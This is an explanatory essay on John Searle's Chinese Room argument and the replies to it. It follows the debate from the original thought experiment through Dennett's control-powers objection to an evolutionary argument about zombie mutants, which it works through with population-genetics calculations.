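# Could a system converse competently without understanding, and could it survive natural selection? The Chinese Room debate

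## What would it be to converse well and understand nothing?

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether running a computer program could be enough for understanding a language. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who understands no Chinese but answers written questions in it as well as a native speaker does, purely by following rules for handling the symbols. He concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about that conclusion for more than four decades. Some of them have also asked whether a system that talks so well and understands so little, as Searle supposed, could exist in the real world, and whether natural selection could act differently on it than on a system that understands.

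### The room and its target

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains how humans do the same. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader answers no, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they filled in what the story left out from a "script", a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Schank's own account was fairly technical.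 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him explaining that by "understand" he meant that the program could build a linked causal chain of concepts representing the events of the story. Searle noted that Schank need not hold the stronger view that the machine understands the story just as a reader does.

To test that stronger view, Searle imagined himself in the computer's place. He is locked in a room, knows no Chinese, and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with a rule book in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. A third batch arrives with further rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his Reith Lectures for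 BBC radio, Searle (1984) gave the example of taking a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and putting it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the rule book the program.

After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody reading his Chinese answers can tell them from a native speaker's. The same people also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The English answers serve as a control, because both sets look equally good from outside but he understands only the English.

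The room therefore passes the Turing test for Chinese. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a computer can pass for a human being in typed conversation, we should count it as intelligent. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) attacked a version of this view on which a computer has a cognitive ability if an expert cannot distinguish its performance from that of a human who has it. Turing may have claimed less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he held only that a successful conversation would warrant us in attributing thought to the machine, and he offered no account of what thought is. Someone who holds this weaker view can admit that the people outside the room are mistaken and still say that they had good evidence.

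### From the story to an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the 1980 argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument depends almost entirely on line 2, which Searle thought obvious. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood stories in English fully, in French less well, in German even less and in Chinese not at all. He needed only clear cases at the two extremes, and he placed the computer with his car and his adding machine, among the things that understand nothing. The room is meant to show that a program is not sufficient for understanding. Searle also thought it likely that programs contribute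 nothing to human understanding, but he said that he had not demonstrated this.

Later he gave the argument a more general form. It appears in the 1984 lecture and, with tidier wording, in the 1990 article, where Searle called the premises axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic: they specify operations on symbols without reference to any meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics: a thought about an election is about that election.
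3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room's contribution to this version of the argument is less clear than it looks. In 1984 Searle called the premise about syntax and semantics a conceptual truth and described the room as a parable that reminds us of something we knew all along. In 1990 he wrote that the room had demonstrated the premise, and a few lines later that the premise is, at one level, true by definition. If it is true by definition, the story only illustrates it. Several critics have asked whether the definition fits a working machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not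 sufficient for making a cake. A running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, is a physical process with causes and effects.

Searle replied that real computers do have physical powers, and that his own gave off heat and a humming noise, but that believers in strong AI cannot appeal to such powers because they say the hardware is irrelevant. The symbols alone do not determine what they mean. The man in the room could read them as moves in a chess game, and a passer-by at the window could read the same symbols as stock-market predictions. This argument works against anyone who thinks that symbols have meaning merely because of their shape and order. It is weaker against functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system and not by its material. A functionalist can say that the important thing is the pattern of causes and effects that a program sets up in whatever hardware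 runs it, and that this pattern is more than syntax but does not depend on silicon.

Searle proposed instead that brains produce minds through what he called their causal powers. From the further axiom that brains cause minds, he inferred that any other system able to cause a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, much as an electric engine must deliver at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. Searle did not say which features of neurons give them these powers. He did not confine thought to living tissue, and he regarded the question whether silicon could produce a mind as "up for grabs". But he claimed that it could not do so merely by running a program, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the psychologist Steven Pinker replied that the causal powers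 seem to lie in the patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing. If Pinker is right, a computer might have them.

### Who would do the understanding?

Proponents of the systems reply, the most common objection, accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this matters. They argue that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Georges Rey, one of these proponents, compared the man to a computer's central processing unit. Paul and Patricia Churchland made the related point that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

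Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese, so he argued that the system would not either.

The last step is open to question, because a person may contain something that can do what the person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations we need for catching a cricket ball. David Cole and Ned Block went further and argued that memorising the program would produce something like multiple personality, with two minds in one head and the English speaker unaware of what the Chinese speaker knows. Cole supported this by considering how the conversation would go. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did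 you have for breakfast?", the replies will express the memories and opinions of whatever character the program describes, rather than give Searle's own height or breakfast. So if anybody means those answers, it is someone other than Searle, and we can learn nothing about that other mind from his ignorance of Chinese.

Searle had anticipated part of this in 1980. He imagined that the man who has memorised everything contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He said the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only the rule that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He added that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the man gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that Cole and Block cannot prove that a Chinese-speaking mind exists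 by pointing to the answers, but he cannot prove that none exists by reporting what his English-speaking mind knows. The two-minds answer therefore weakens his case, which now rests on our finding it intelligible that the memorised program could produce good answers with no mind behind them. Many people do find it intelligible. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, for one, thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding should accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness.

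Other critics concede the point about a sealed room, but argue that if the computer were put inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and limbs to act with, its symbols would acquire meaning from their connections with things. Searle replied by moving the room into the robot's head. The camera now sends the man more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. Searle said in 1984 that when the robot picks up a hamburger, the symbol for hamburger comes into the room, and the man still has no way of knowing what it means. He also thought that defenders of this robot reply had already given up strong AI, because they were asking for causal relations with the outside world on top of symbol manipulation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with him that the program alone is not enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia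 of Philosophy, Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of causal link, not that every link would fail.

### Three senses of "understanding"

This disagreement is partly about machines and partly about the word "understanding", which writers on the Chinese Room use in at least three senses. In the functional sense, a system understands a word if it can do what competent speakers do with it, such as answering questions and drawing the right inferences. In the contentful sense, it understands a word if it has states that are about the thing the word stands for, so that they can be true or false of that thing. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. In the conscious sense, understanding requires a subject who grasps the meaning and experiences grasping it.

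Schank's program had a little functional understanding of the word "hamburger", since it could work out that the man in the story did not eat his. It is much harder to argue that anything in the program was about hamburgers. Its symbol for them was linked to symbols for waiters, bills and tips, but none of these symbols had any connection with a hamburger except through the people who wrote the program and read its output. Similarly, the word on a printed menu is about hamburgers only because diners and cooks use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A hungry person's thought of a hamburger has original intentionality, because it is about hamburgers without needing an interpreter.

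Suppose a robot picks out hamburgers by sight, fetches one when a customer asks, and revises its records when the object turns out to be plastic. If Fodor and others are right that suitable causal connections give a symbol its content, the robot has states that are really about hamburgers. It would then understand the word "hamburger" in the functional and contentful senses, but nobody has yet given a reason to think it has any experience. Stevan Harnad, who has long defended Searle, argues that even a robot whose symbols have the right connections with the world may lack the feeling of understanding.

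Someone could also respond correctly while having the wrong conscious understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?", has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14, and still answers "12". Similarly, a cook might hear an order for a hamburger, have the experience that normally accompanies an order for pancakes, and serve the hamburger. Such a case is strange, but it can be described, and it casts some doubt on the idea that the experience guides the use of the word.

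Searle ties content to consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he identifies intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality, so for him the robot's states would only seem to be about hamburgers. By 2010 he was stating the conclusion of the Chinese Room in terms of consciousness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the 1980 argument does not directly support. As a result, the two sides often argue about different kinds of understanding. Showing that a machine has functional understanding does not contradict Searle, who assumed from the start that the room gives all the right answers. And his denial of conscious understanding leaves open whether the machine has states with content in Fodor's sense.

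### Possible in what sense?

The idea of a system that converses fluently but understands nothing raises three separate questions. The conceptual question is whether we can describe such a system without contradicting ourselves. The practical question is whether it could exist, given the actual limits of matter, time and energy. The evolutionary question is whether it could arise by mutation and persist under natural selection in competition with creatures that understand.

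To refute strong AI, Searle needs to answer only the conceptual question. In 1990 he stressed that believers in strong AI say a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because they hold that there is nothing more to thinking than running the right program. A single coherent case of the program running without understanding is enough to refute that claim. If P stands for running the program and U for understanding, strong AI is the claim □(P → U), that necessarily whatever runs the program understands. Searle needs only its negation, ◇(P ∧ ¬U), that something could run the program and not understand. It would not matter if nobody could ever write the rule book, or if the man took centuries over each reply. Searle said in 1984 that his refutation was completely independent of any state of technology, and on this reading he was right.

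Being able to picture the scene easily does not quite settle even the conceptual question. Larry Hauser accused Searle of reasoning like Descartes, who inferred that he could exist without a body because he could imagine himself without one. It may seem to the man that he understands nothing, but he may be wrong. A critic who holds that good enough conversation simply is understanding will also say that the description contradicts itself, however vivid it is.

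Showing that a system could conceivably converse well without understanding would not settle whether any actual system does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted "logical" strong AI, the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. But they defended "empirical" strong AI, the thesis that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. The Chinese Room gives no evidence against this second thesis. It may be that a system without understanding is conceivable, but that every system able to keep up a real conversation does understand because no workable design can do without understanding.

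Near the end of his 1980 paper, Searle claimed more than he needed to. He called it "both conceptually and empirically possible" for a system to match human abilities in some area without any intentionality, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. The adding machine does show this for arithmetic, but it does not follow that the same is possible for conversation, where a question may be about anything. The rest of this report addresses the practical and evolutionary questions this raises, which remain open whoever wins the argument over strong AI.

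### Two kinds of duplicate

Both questions call for a distinction that the literature often blurs. A behavioural duplicate of a person would act exactly as that person would in every situation, whatever went on inside it. A physical duplicate would match the person inside as well, molecule for molecule. Searle took opposite views of the two. In the 1984 lecture Searle said that a machine indistinguishable from a human being, molecule for molecule, would presumably be able to think, because if you can duplicate the causes you can presumably duplicate the effects. A machine that only behaved like a human being because it ran a program would, he held, have no understanding on that account. (The original room falls short even of behavioural duplication, as Rey pointed out, since a real Chinese speaker also sees things and moves about. The robot version comes closer.)

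Searle considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the brain's organisation in a different material. A functionalist expects this system to understand Chinese and Searle does not, though they would agree about an exact physical copy of the brain.

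The blurring has affected the word "zombie" most. In the strict philosophical sense, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Many writers use the term more loosely, for anything that looks and behaves like a person but has no experience, whatever is inside it. The Chinese Room does not support the possibility of zombies in the strict sense. The man with his rule book is physically nothing like a Chinese speaker, and if brains cause minds, as Searle maintained, then an exact copy of a working brain would also cause a mind.

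The difference between physical and behavioural duplicates matters once we consider natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if we cannot tell zombies from people who understand, then neither could our ancestors' predators, mates and fellow tribe members, so no selective factor in human evolution could have distinguished between them. This is hard to resist for physical duplicates, which would have the same bodies and the same needs. The argument is more limited for behavioural duplicates, because two creatures might act alike in every situation while one needed a far larger brain or much more food to do so, and natural selection acts on those differences too.

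## How does the argument from natural selection run?

The evolutionary argument is usually told as a story. A mutation produces a human who lacks the causal powers that Searle thinks a brain needs for a mind, but who acts exactly like everyone else and reproduces normally. The mutant's design is slightly simpler than ours, so natural selection favours its descendants, and people with minds eventually die out. If Searle is right, then, the people alive today are most likely zombies, although they all insist that they are conscious.

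People who retell this story credit it to Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), the American philosopher who argued with Searle about the Chinese Room for decades. They also call the mutant a philosophical zombie. The mutant is only a behavioural duplicate, because its design is simpler, and a zombie in the strict sense must be a physical duplicate. Dennett published an objection that resembles the story, but his fullest statements of it, in 1982 and 1987, contain no mutant, and this difference affects whether the argument works.

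### Control powers and causal powers

Dennett's first answer to Searle was *The Milk of Human Intentionality* (Dennett, 1980), a three-page commentary and one of 27 that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published on Searle's paper. The title refers to Searle's comparison of intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which he made because he thought that intentionality, too, depends on a particular biochemistry. Dennett recalled the commentary two years later in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He had called Searle's article sophistry and claimed that he understands English but his brain does not. Searle had replied that this was as implausible as saying that Dennett digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett thought that this reply depended entirely on the choice of verb, since nobody would say that a stomach enjoys pizza.

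The 1982 letter also contains the distinction behind the evolutionary argument. Dennett pointed out that a program running on real hardware, with sensors and motors attached, can control an oil refinery or guide a nuclear missile to its target. He called these abilities control powers. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program in suitable hardware could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain, and so could control everything a human body does. But Searle held that whether this body had a mind would depend on further causal powers of the hardware. These powers would make no difference that other people could detect in the body's behaviour, even in what it said about its feelings.

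Dennett asked where the effects of these further powers would show up. If the effects are physical, an outsider should be able to detect them in principle. If only the subject can detect them, Searle looks like a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is not physical, and Searle firmly denied being one. Dennett added that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food. Likewise, he thought that a body with an artificial brain that duplicated all the control powers of a natural one would have a mind in the only sense that makes sense.

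In his reply, printed with the letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle said he saw nothing absurd in two systems having the same control powers when only one of them has mental states. He compared them to a steam engine and an electric one, which can haul the same train equally fast although they work in different ways. This is a fair answer to Dennett's charge of absurdity. Neither man was discussing resources, but the example also shows that systems can perform equally well while needing different ones. A railway company would still care which locomotive it chose, because one needs coal, water and a fireman and the other needs overhead wires. In biology, such differences affect which organisms survive.

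In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1987) separated two claims that readers of Searle easily confuse. Searle's own claim is that no computer program by itself could produce mental phenomena with content, as a brain does. The other is that nobody could program a digital computer to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being. Dennett considered the first claim incoherent but thought the second might well be true, because computers might prove too slow. He was ready to bet that anything as clever in real time as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would have an organic brain controlling it. Dennett took the brain's causal powers as seriously as Searle did, but he was concerned with its powers to guide a body through life.

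Dennett quoted from Searle's letters and a then-unpublished essay to show how completely Searle separated the two kinds of power. Searle wrote that a robot could function successfully in the world and still be "a total zombie", and he told Dennett that control powers by themselves are irrelevant to having a mind. Dennett concluded that, on Searle's view, a human body without a mind could fend for itself just as well as a body with one. This is the closest the chapter comes to an evolutionary argument. A reader who knows some biology can add that creatures that fend for themselves equally well should also survive equally well.

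The chapter also describes people who resemble the mutants. Dennett suggested that if the brain's extra power is undetectable from outside, perhaps only some human brains have it. The brains of left-handed people, for instance, might merely mimic the control powers of brains that produce genuine intentionality. Asking left-handers whether they have minds would not help, since they would say yes in either case. Like the mutants at first, they would live unnoticed among the rest of us. But Dennett did not give them a simpler design, and they do not outbreed anyone. He used them to ask how Searle could know that other people's brains produce intentionality.

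Dennett's description of Searle's extra power fits badly with the mutation story. He used "behaviour" broadly, to cover every process that other people can observe, including those in the gut or in a person's RNA. He complained that the power Searle imagined has, by Searle's own admission, no telltale effect on behaviour, outside the body or inside it. But a power that used up energy or tissue would have an effect inside the body. If this power has none, losing it saves no energy or tissue, so the mutant gains no advantage from the loss alone. The mutant's advantage in the story comes from an additional assumption, that its design is simpler.

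### Where the mutant comes from

Neither the 1982 letter nor *Fast Thinking* mentions natural selection. The version of the mutation story that circulates online cites three sources, none of them by Dennett. One is David Cole's article on the Chinese Room in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which includes an evolutionary argument but no mutant or extinction. The others are a 2005 paper by Stevan Harnad and page 271 of Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of artificial intelligence.

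Crevier's book is the most likely origin of the mutation story, if only because it is the earliest of the three. A few pages later it quotes Dennett mocking "woo woo West Coast emergence", his name for the idea that a mind appears when a system becomes complicated enough, so he may have told Crevier the mutation story as well. He may also have published it. In a later letter to the *New York Review*, Dennett complained that Searle had ignored his criticisms of the Chinese Room, and listed eight years between 1980 and 1993 in which he had published them. The story could be in one of those publications. Until somebody finds it there, it is safest to credit Dennett with the contrast between two kinds of power, and to treat the mutant, the simpler design and the dying out of the original humans as a story told about his views.

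### Cole's version

Cole's own argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and duplicating it. Searle often pointed out that nobody mistakes a computer simulation of digestion for real digestion, and he thought simulated understanding was just as far from real understanding. But the two cases differ in how they affect survival. An animal with a simulated stomach would starve, which explains why animals have real ones. An animal with simulated understanding, as Searle describes it, would be no worse off, since he allowed that even his network of water pipes could cope with the world as well as a human does.

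Cole argues that this creates a biological problem. Selection can favour the creative and intelligent use of information about the environment if it affects what the organism does. But selection cannot favour understanding if a creature that understands never acts differently from one that does not. Searle believed that understanding is a property of certain biological systems, which are presumably products of evolution, so he faces a puzzle about how and why they could have evolved.

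In Cole's terms, Searle has made understanding epiphenomenal, meaning that brains cause it but it has no effects. Cole imagines a robot whose human companion says it is sad that the robot understands nothing. The robot replies that it knows, because an American philosopher proved it long ago, and suggests returning to their conversation about unreliable narrators in Brontë. If such a robot is possible, it is hard to see what understanding would add.

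Cole asks how understanding could have arisen and spread if it never made a difference to what anybody did. His claim is much weaker than the mutation story, because he does not say that creatures without understanding would drive out the others, or that we are probably descended from them. His question is a problem even for someone certain that people understand, and it does not depend on zombies ever having existed.

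### The premises

The reasoning that Cole and the mutation story share has two premises:

1. For any creature that understands, there could be another that behaves in the same way in every situation and understands nothing.
2. Natural selection favours one inherited design over another only because of how the creatures behave and what their bodies cost to build and run.
3. Therefore selection cannot favour understanding for the sake of anything it enables a creature to do.

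The zombie conclusion needs more:

4. The version without understanding can arise by mutation, and it costs less than the version with understanding.
5. Therefore, once it has arisen, it will tend to replace the version with understanding.

The first premise is Searle's, and his critics assume it to see what follows. Dennett doubted that it holds in practice for anything but organic brains, as his bet about C-3PO shows. A coherent description was enough for Searle's case against strong AI, but the evolutionary argument requires a duplicate that living tissue could grow into, because natural selection acts only on real creatures that reproduce and compete.

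In another respect, the first premise is stronger than the argument requires. Selection depends on the situations that organisms actually meet, so the duplicate does not have to match us in every imaginable situation. A hunter 100,000 years ago who would have been bad at discussing Brontë would not have had fewer children for that reason. If understanding affected behavior only in situations that never arose, selection would not have favored it any more than if it never affected behavior at all.

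The second premise adds the brain's drawbacks to Cole's formulation, which mentions only behaviour. These drawbacks include the food that a brain uses, the years it takes to grow, and the danger to mothers of giving birth to babies with large heads. Let b be the average number of surviving offspring that a creature would have if its brain had no drawbacks, and let c be the number it loses because of them. A creature that understands then leaves b − c₁ offspring, and its duplicate leaves b − c₂. The two behave alike, so b is the same for both, and the duplicate's advantage is c₁ − c₂.

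This is why step 3 needs the words "for the sake of anything it enables a creature to do", without which the conclusion would not follow. If understanding takes fewer resources to produce a given kind of behaviour, c₁ is smaller than c₂ and selection favours the creatures that understand, even though nobody could tell them apart from the others by watching. Understanding might also spread as a by-product of something else that selection favours, which is one of the answers open to Searle. Cole's puzzle therefore assumes that understanding doesn't save resources, while the mutation story makes the further assumption that it uses more of them.

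Whether the mutant would use less energy than we do because it lacks understanding depends on what understanding is. In 1982 Dennett teased Searle for sometimes sounding as if intentionality were a marvellous fluid that the brain secretes. If it were, a brain that stopped secreting it might well need less food, just as a mammal that stopped producing milk would save a great deal of energy. Searle rejected this picture in his reply in The New York Review of Books, saying that conscious states such as thirst are not an extra juice but features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron, much as liquidity is a feature of water. Nobody can save energy by making water without the liquidity. If Searle is right, a mutation could not simply delete understanding and leave the rest of the brain as it was. The mutant would need different machinery to produce the same behaviour, and that machinery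 might use less energy than ours, the same amount, or more.

### One mutant among ten thousand

A numerical example shows the effect of a reproductive disadvantage that comes with understanding. A population stays at 10,000 individuals and, to keep the mathematics simple, is haploid. Each individual carries one copy of each gene and passes it on to all its offspring. (Humans carry two copies, which changes the details but not the lesson.) One individual is born with a mutation that removes understanding but leaves behaviour unchanged. The mutant's reproductive advantage is s, so s = 0.01 means that mutants leave on average 101 offspring for every 100 that the others leave.

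A mutant with this advantage will still probably leave no trace. Suppose that the number of surviving offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s, following the Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent chance events. The chance that our mutant has no surviving offspring at all is then e^(−1.01), or about 36%. Its children, if it has any, run a similar risk. Let p be the chance that the mutant's line escapes this early danger and survives for good. The line dies out only if the line of every one of its children dies out, and for Poisson numbers this gives the equation

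1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s, so an advantage of 1% gives the mutant's line about a 2% chance of survival. A line that grows large enough to escape early extinction will almost certainly take over the population.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a more general formula in 1962, which also covers mutations that make no difference or do harm. For a haploid population of N individuals, the chance that the descendants of a single mutant eventually make up the whole population is approximately

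u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The top of the fraction is close to 2s. The bottom includes the population size, N, and is practically equal to 1 when N is 10,000 and s is 0.01. When s is zero the formula gives 0/0, but as s shrinks towards zero the result approaches 1/N. This is because, if no individual has an advantage, the whole population will eventually descend from just one of the 10,000 present at the start, and each has the same chance of being that one.

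| Mutant's offspring compared with the others' | Chance that its descendants take over |
|---|---|
| 1% more | about 2 in 100 |
| 0.001% more | about 1.1 in 10,000 |
| the same | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001% fewer | about 0.9 in 10,000 |
| 1% fewer | about 3 in 10⁸⁹ |

A 1% disadvantage in number of children makes a takeover practically impossible, although it would be hard to notice in any one mutant's life. An advantage of a thousandth of a percent barely raises the chance of a takeover above pure luck. "A bit simpler" is therefore too vague to support the story, because the advantage must be large enough to outweigh chance in a population of the given size. It could be large enough, because the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a mutant that ran its brain on 5% less would save about 1% of the total. Whether it would then have 1% more children would depend on how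 often people went hungry.

We can also estimate how long the mutation takes to spread, if it does. The population starts with one mutant and 9,999 others. With a 1% advantage, the ratio of mutants to others grows by about 1% per generation, so after t generations it is about e^(0.01t)/9,999. The two groups are equal in number when this ratio reaches 1, at t = ln(9,999)/0.01, or about 920 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 23,000 years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. This calculation assumes smooth growth from the first mutant onwards. In practice, mutant lines that avoid dying out early have usually grown faster than expected at the start by chance, so the average time for a successful mutation is shorter, nearer to 600 generations.

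The mutation in the story can happen many times. Suppose that one birth in 100,000 produces such a mutant. A population of 10,000 will then have one every ten generations on average. If each has a 2% chance of success, the first successful one will appear after about 500 generations. So someone who accepts premise 4, and a saving of about this size, has good reason to expect that zombies would have replaced people with minds long ago.

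Without the saving, mutants still appear every ten generations, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so the first success takes about 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years. Even then, selection has not favoured the mutation. It has spread by random change, which biologists call genetic drift, and drift could just as well spread the opposite mutation, from zombies to people with minds.

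Drift further complicates Cole's puzzle. Mutations break complicated things more often than they build them, so a complicated feature that does nothing for its owner tends to decay. Many cave fish have lost their eyes, and biologists still disagree about how much of the loss is due to drift and how much to the energy the fish save by not growing them. If understanding were separate and useless, we might expect it to decay too, though slowly, but this again assumes that a mutation could remove understanding without damaging the mechanisms that produce behaviour.

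Two creatures that behave alike and use the same resources are equally likely to survive and reproduce, even if only one of them understands. Selection will therefore not favor the one that understands, as Cole says, but it will not favor the zombie either. To argue that zombies would replace creatures that understand, someone would have to show that understanding takes extra resources, and neither Cole's article nor *Fast Thinking* gives any reason to believe that it does.

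## Does it follow that we are zombies?

The mutation story ends with people who understand nothing but insist that they do, and it suggests that we are those people. A critic of Searle can call this absurd and blame his separation of control powers from the causal powers that produce minds, since the story depends on that separation. A bolder reader can accept that we are zombies. A more cautious reader can deny it and conclude that one of the premises must be false, without yet saying which.

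The story's absurd conclusion does not refute Searle's distinction, because the story also depends on the unsupported premise that the mutant needs fewer resources. Searle can reject that premise and keep the distinction, though he still has to answer Cole's weaker puzzle.

Nobody can hold Searle's view, accept that we are zombies and still claim to have followed the argument. If people today lack only conscious understanding, they may still have beliefs about brains and mutations, and they can follow an argument that they are zombies and accept it. If they also lack contentful understanding, their words aren't about anything. "We are zombies" would then express no thought about us, and nobody could have weighed the premises and found them convincing. Searle ties content to consciousness, so on his view anyone who lacks conscious understanding also lacks contentful understanding.

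### Dennett's zimboes

Some readers think Dennett accepted that we are zombies, and a few of his sentences read that way. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he wrote that we are "not just simple zombies, but zimboes", using a word he had coined in 1991 for zombies that keep track of their own states. A simple zombie pulls its hand off a hot stove. A zimbo also has something that works like a belief about the burn, and something that works like a belief about that belief, and it will complain about the burn the next day.

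Any behavioural duplicate of a person has to be a zimbo, because it must keep track of its own states. The judge in a Turing test can ask what it was like to answer the last question, and then what it is like to think about this one. A machine that didn't track its own states would soon fail. So a zimbo thinks that it is conscious and that its pains hurt, or at least it does whatever zombies do instead of thinking. Believers in zombies must say that the zimbo is wrong, and that neither it nor we could ever discover the error.

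Dennett called the zimbo a strategic move. He wanted a distinction among zombies that his opponents would have to accept, and that could explain everything they used consciousness to explain. They could then either admit that zimboes are conscious, which would make the idea of a zombie self-contradictory, or say that consciousness is something further that even zimboes lack. But zimboes already remember pain, dread it and wonder why it has to hurt, and Dennett thought that anything further had no connection with what we ordinarily call consciousness.

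Dennett therefore intended a reduction to absurdity, and he aimed it at more than Searle. He was willing to call us zimboes because he thought the contrast between zimboes and conscious beings was an illusion, so on his view the label doesn't imply that we lack anything.

Part of Dennett's paper answers the philosophers Flanagan and Polger, who asked in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* why a damage alarm should hurt when sensors connected to the right movements would do. Male luna moths fly for miles towards the scent of a female, and Flanagan and Polger saw no advantage in the moths feeling lust on the way. Dennett replied that he saw no reason to think they do. But in an animal as complicated as a human being, other plans can override a reflex. A strong pain signal then sets off a struggle among these plans, which leaves behind memories, complaints and resolutions to behave differently.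 Dennett thought the hurting consists in all these effects. He pointed out that his account fits zimboes equally well, and believers in zombies will object to it for that reason.

Dennett also thought it was a mistake to ask what consciousness is for, and he compared consciousness to health. Someone could claim that an unhealthy thing could in principle do anything a healthy person does, such as pole vaulting, and then find it mysterious that health exists. The mystery disappears once we see that health is not an extra part we could remove while every organ kept working properly.

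The comparison shows how such a puzzle can arise from a mistake, but it doesn't show that this one does. Given a full description of organs that all work well, nobody can make sense of asking whether their owner is also healthy, but many people can still make sense of asking whether a fully described zimbo feels anything. Dennett was convinced that this question would lose its appeal if philosophers imagined zimboes properly, though he admitted he could not prove this a priori.

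### What one person can know

Most people would give a quicker answer. A woman who speaks English but no Chinese reads that a hamburger arrived burned to a crisp, and she knows what the sentence means. When she looks at the Chinese version, she finds that she doesn't understand it. Searle's story depends on this difference, and she knows it from her own experience, so she is not a zombie.

Her behavioural duplicate would say exactly the same. It would claim to follow the English and not the Chinese, and it would be just as indignant with anyone who doubted it. Her claim is therefore useless to a listener. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second, and here

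P(she says "I understand" | she understands) = P(she says "I understand" | she does not).

But her grounds for believing that she understands include the experience of grasping the sentence, which a zombie lacks. She doesn't find out by listening to herself. Chalmers, who did most to make zombies famous, similarly argues that his belief that he is conscious rests on direct evidence his zombie twin would lack. A drunk driver and a sober one may insist in the same words that they are sober. A policeman can't tell them apart by those words, but the sober driver may still know that he is sober.

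A better version of the rejoinder concerns beliefs instead of words. Dennett argued that for every belief a person has, even about her own experiences, a zombie must have a state that plays the same functional role. If the woman would have been just as convinced that she understood when she understood nothing, her understanding seems to have nothing to do with her conviction, and she is right only by luck.

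The force of this objection depends on the kind of duplicate. The mutant has different machinery, so its conviction may have a different cause from hers. Pressing a fire alarm's test button makes it ring, but that doesn't show that smoke never does. Likewise, her understanding may well cause her to say that she understands, even if something else produces the same words in a mutant. This defence doesn't work against a physical duplicate, which shares every physical cause of her words. Anyone who thinks such a duplicate is possible must say either that her experience justifies her belief without helping to produce it, or that it helps to produce it in some non-physical way.

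The rejoinder therefore only stops her from using her knowledge that she has a mind as public evidence against the mutation story. She still has that knowledge, and it refutes a completed takeover, even though she cannot pass it on. She might still be one of the last people with minds. But a mutation with a 1% advantage can take over in some tens of thousands of years, so she would have to suppose that she happens to live just before the takeover is complete.

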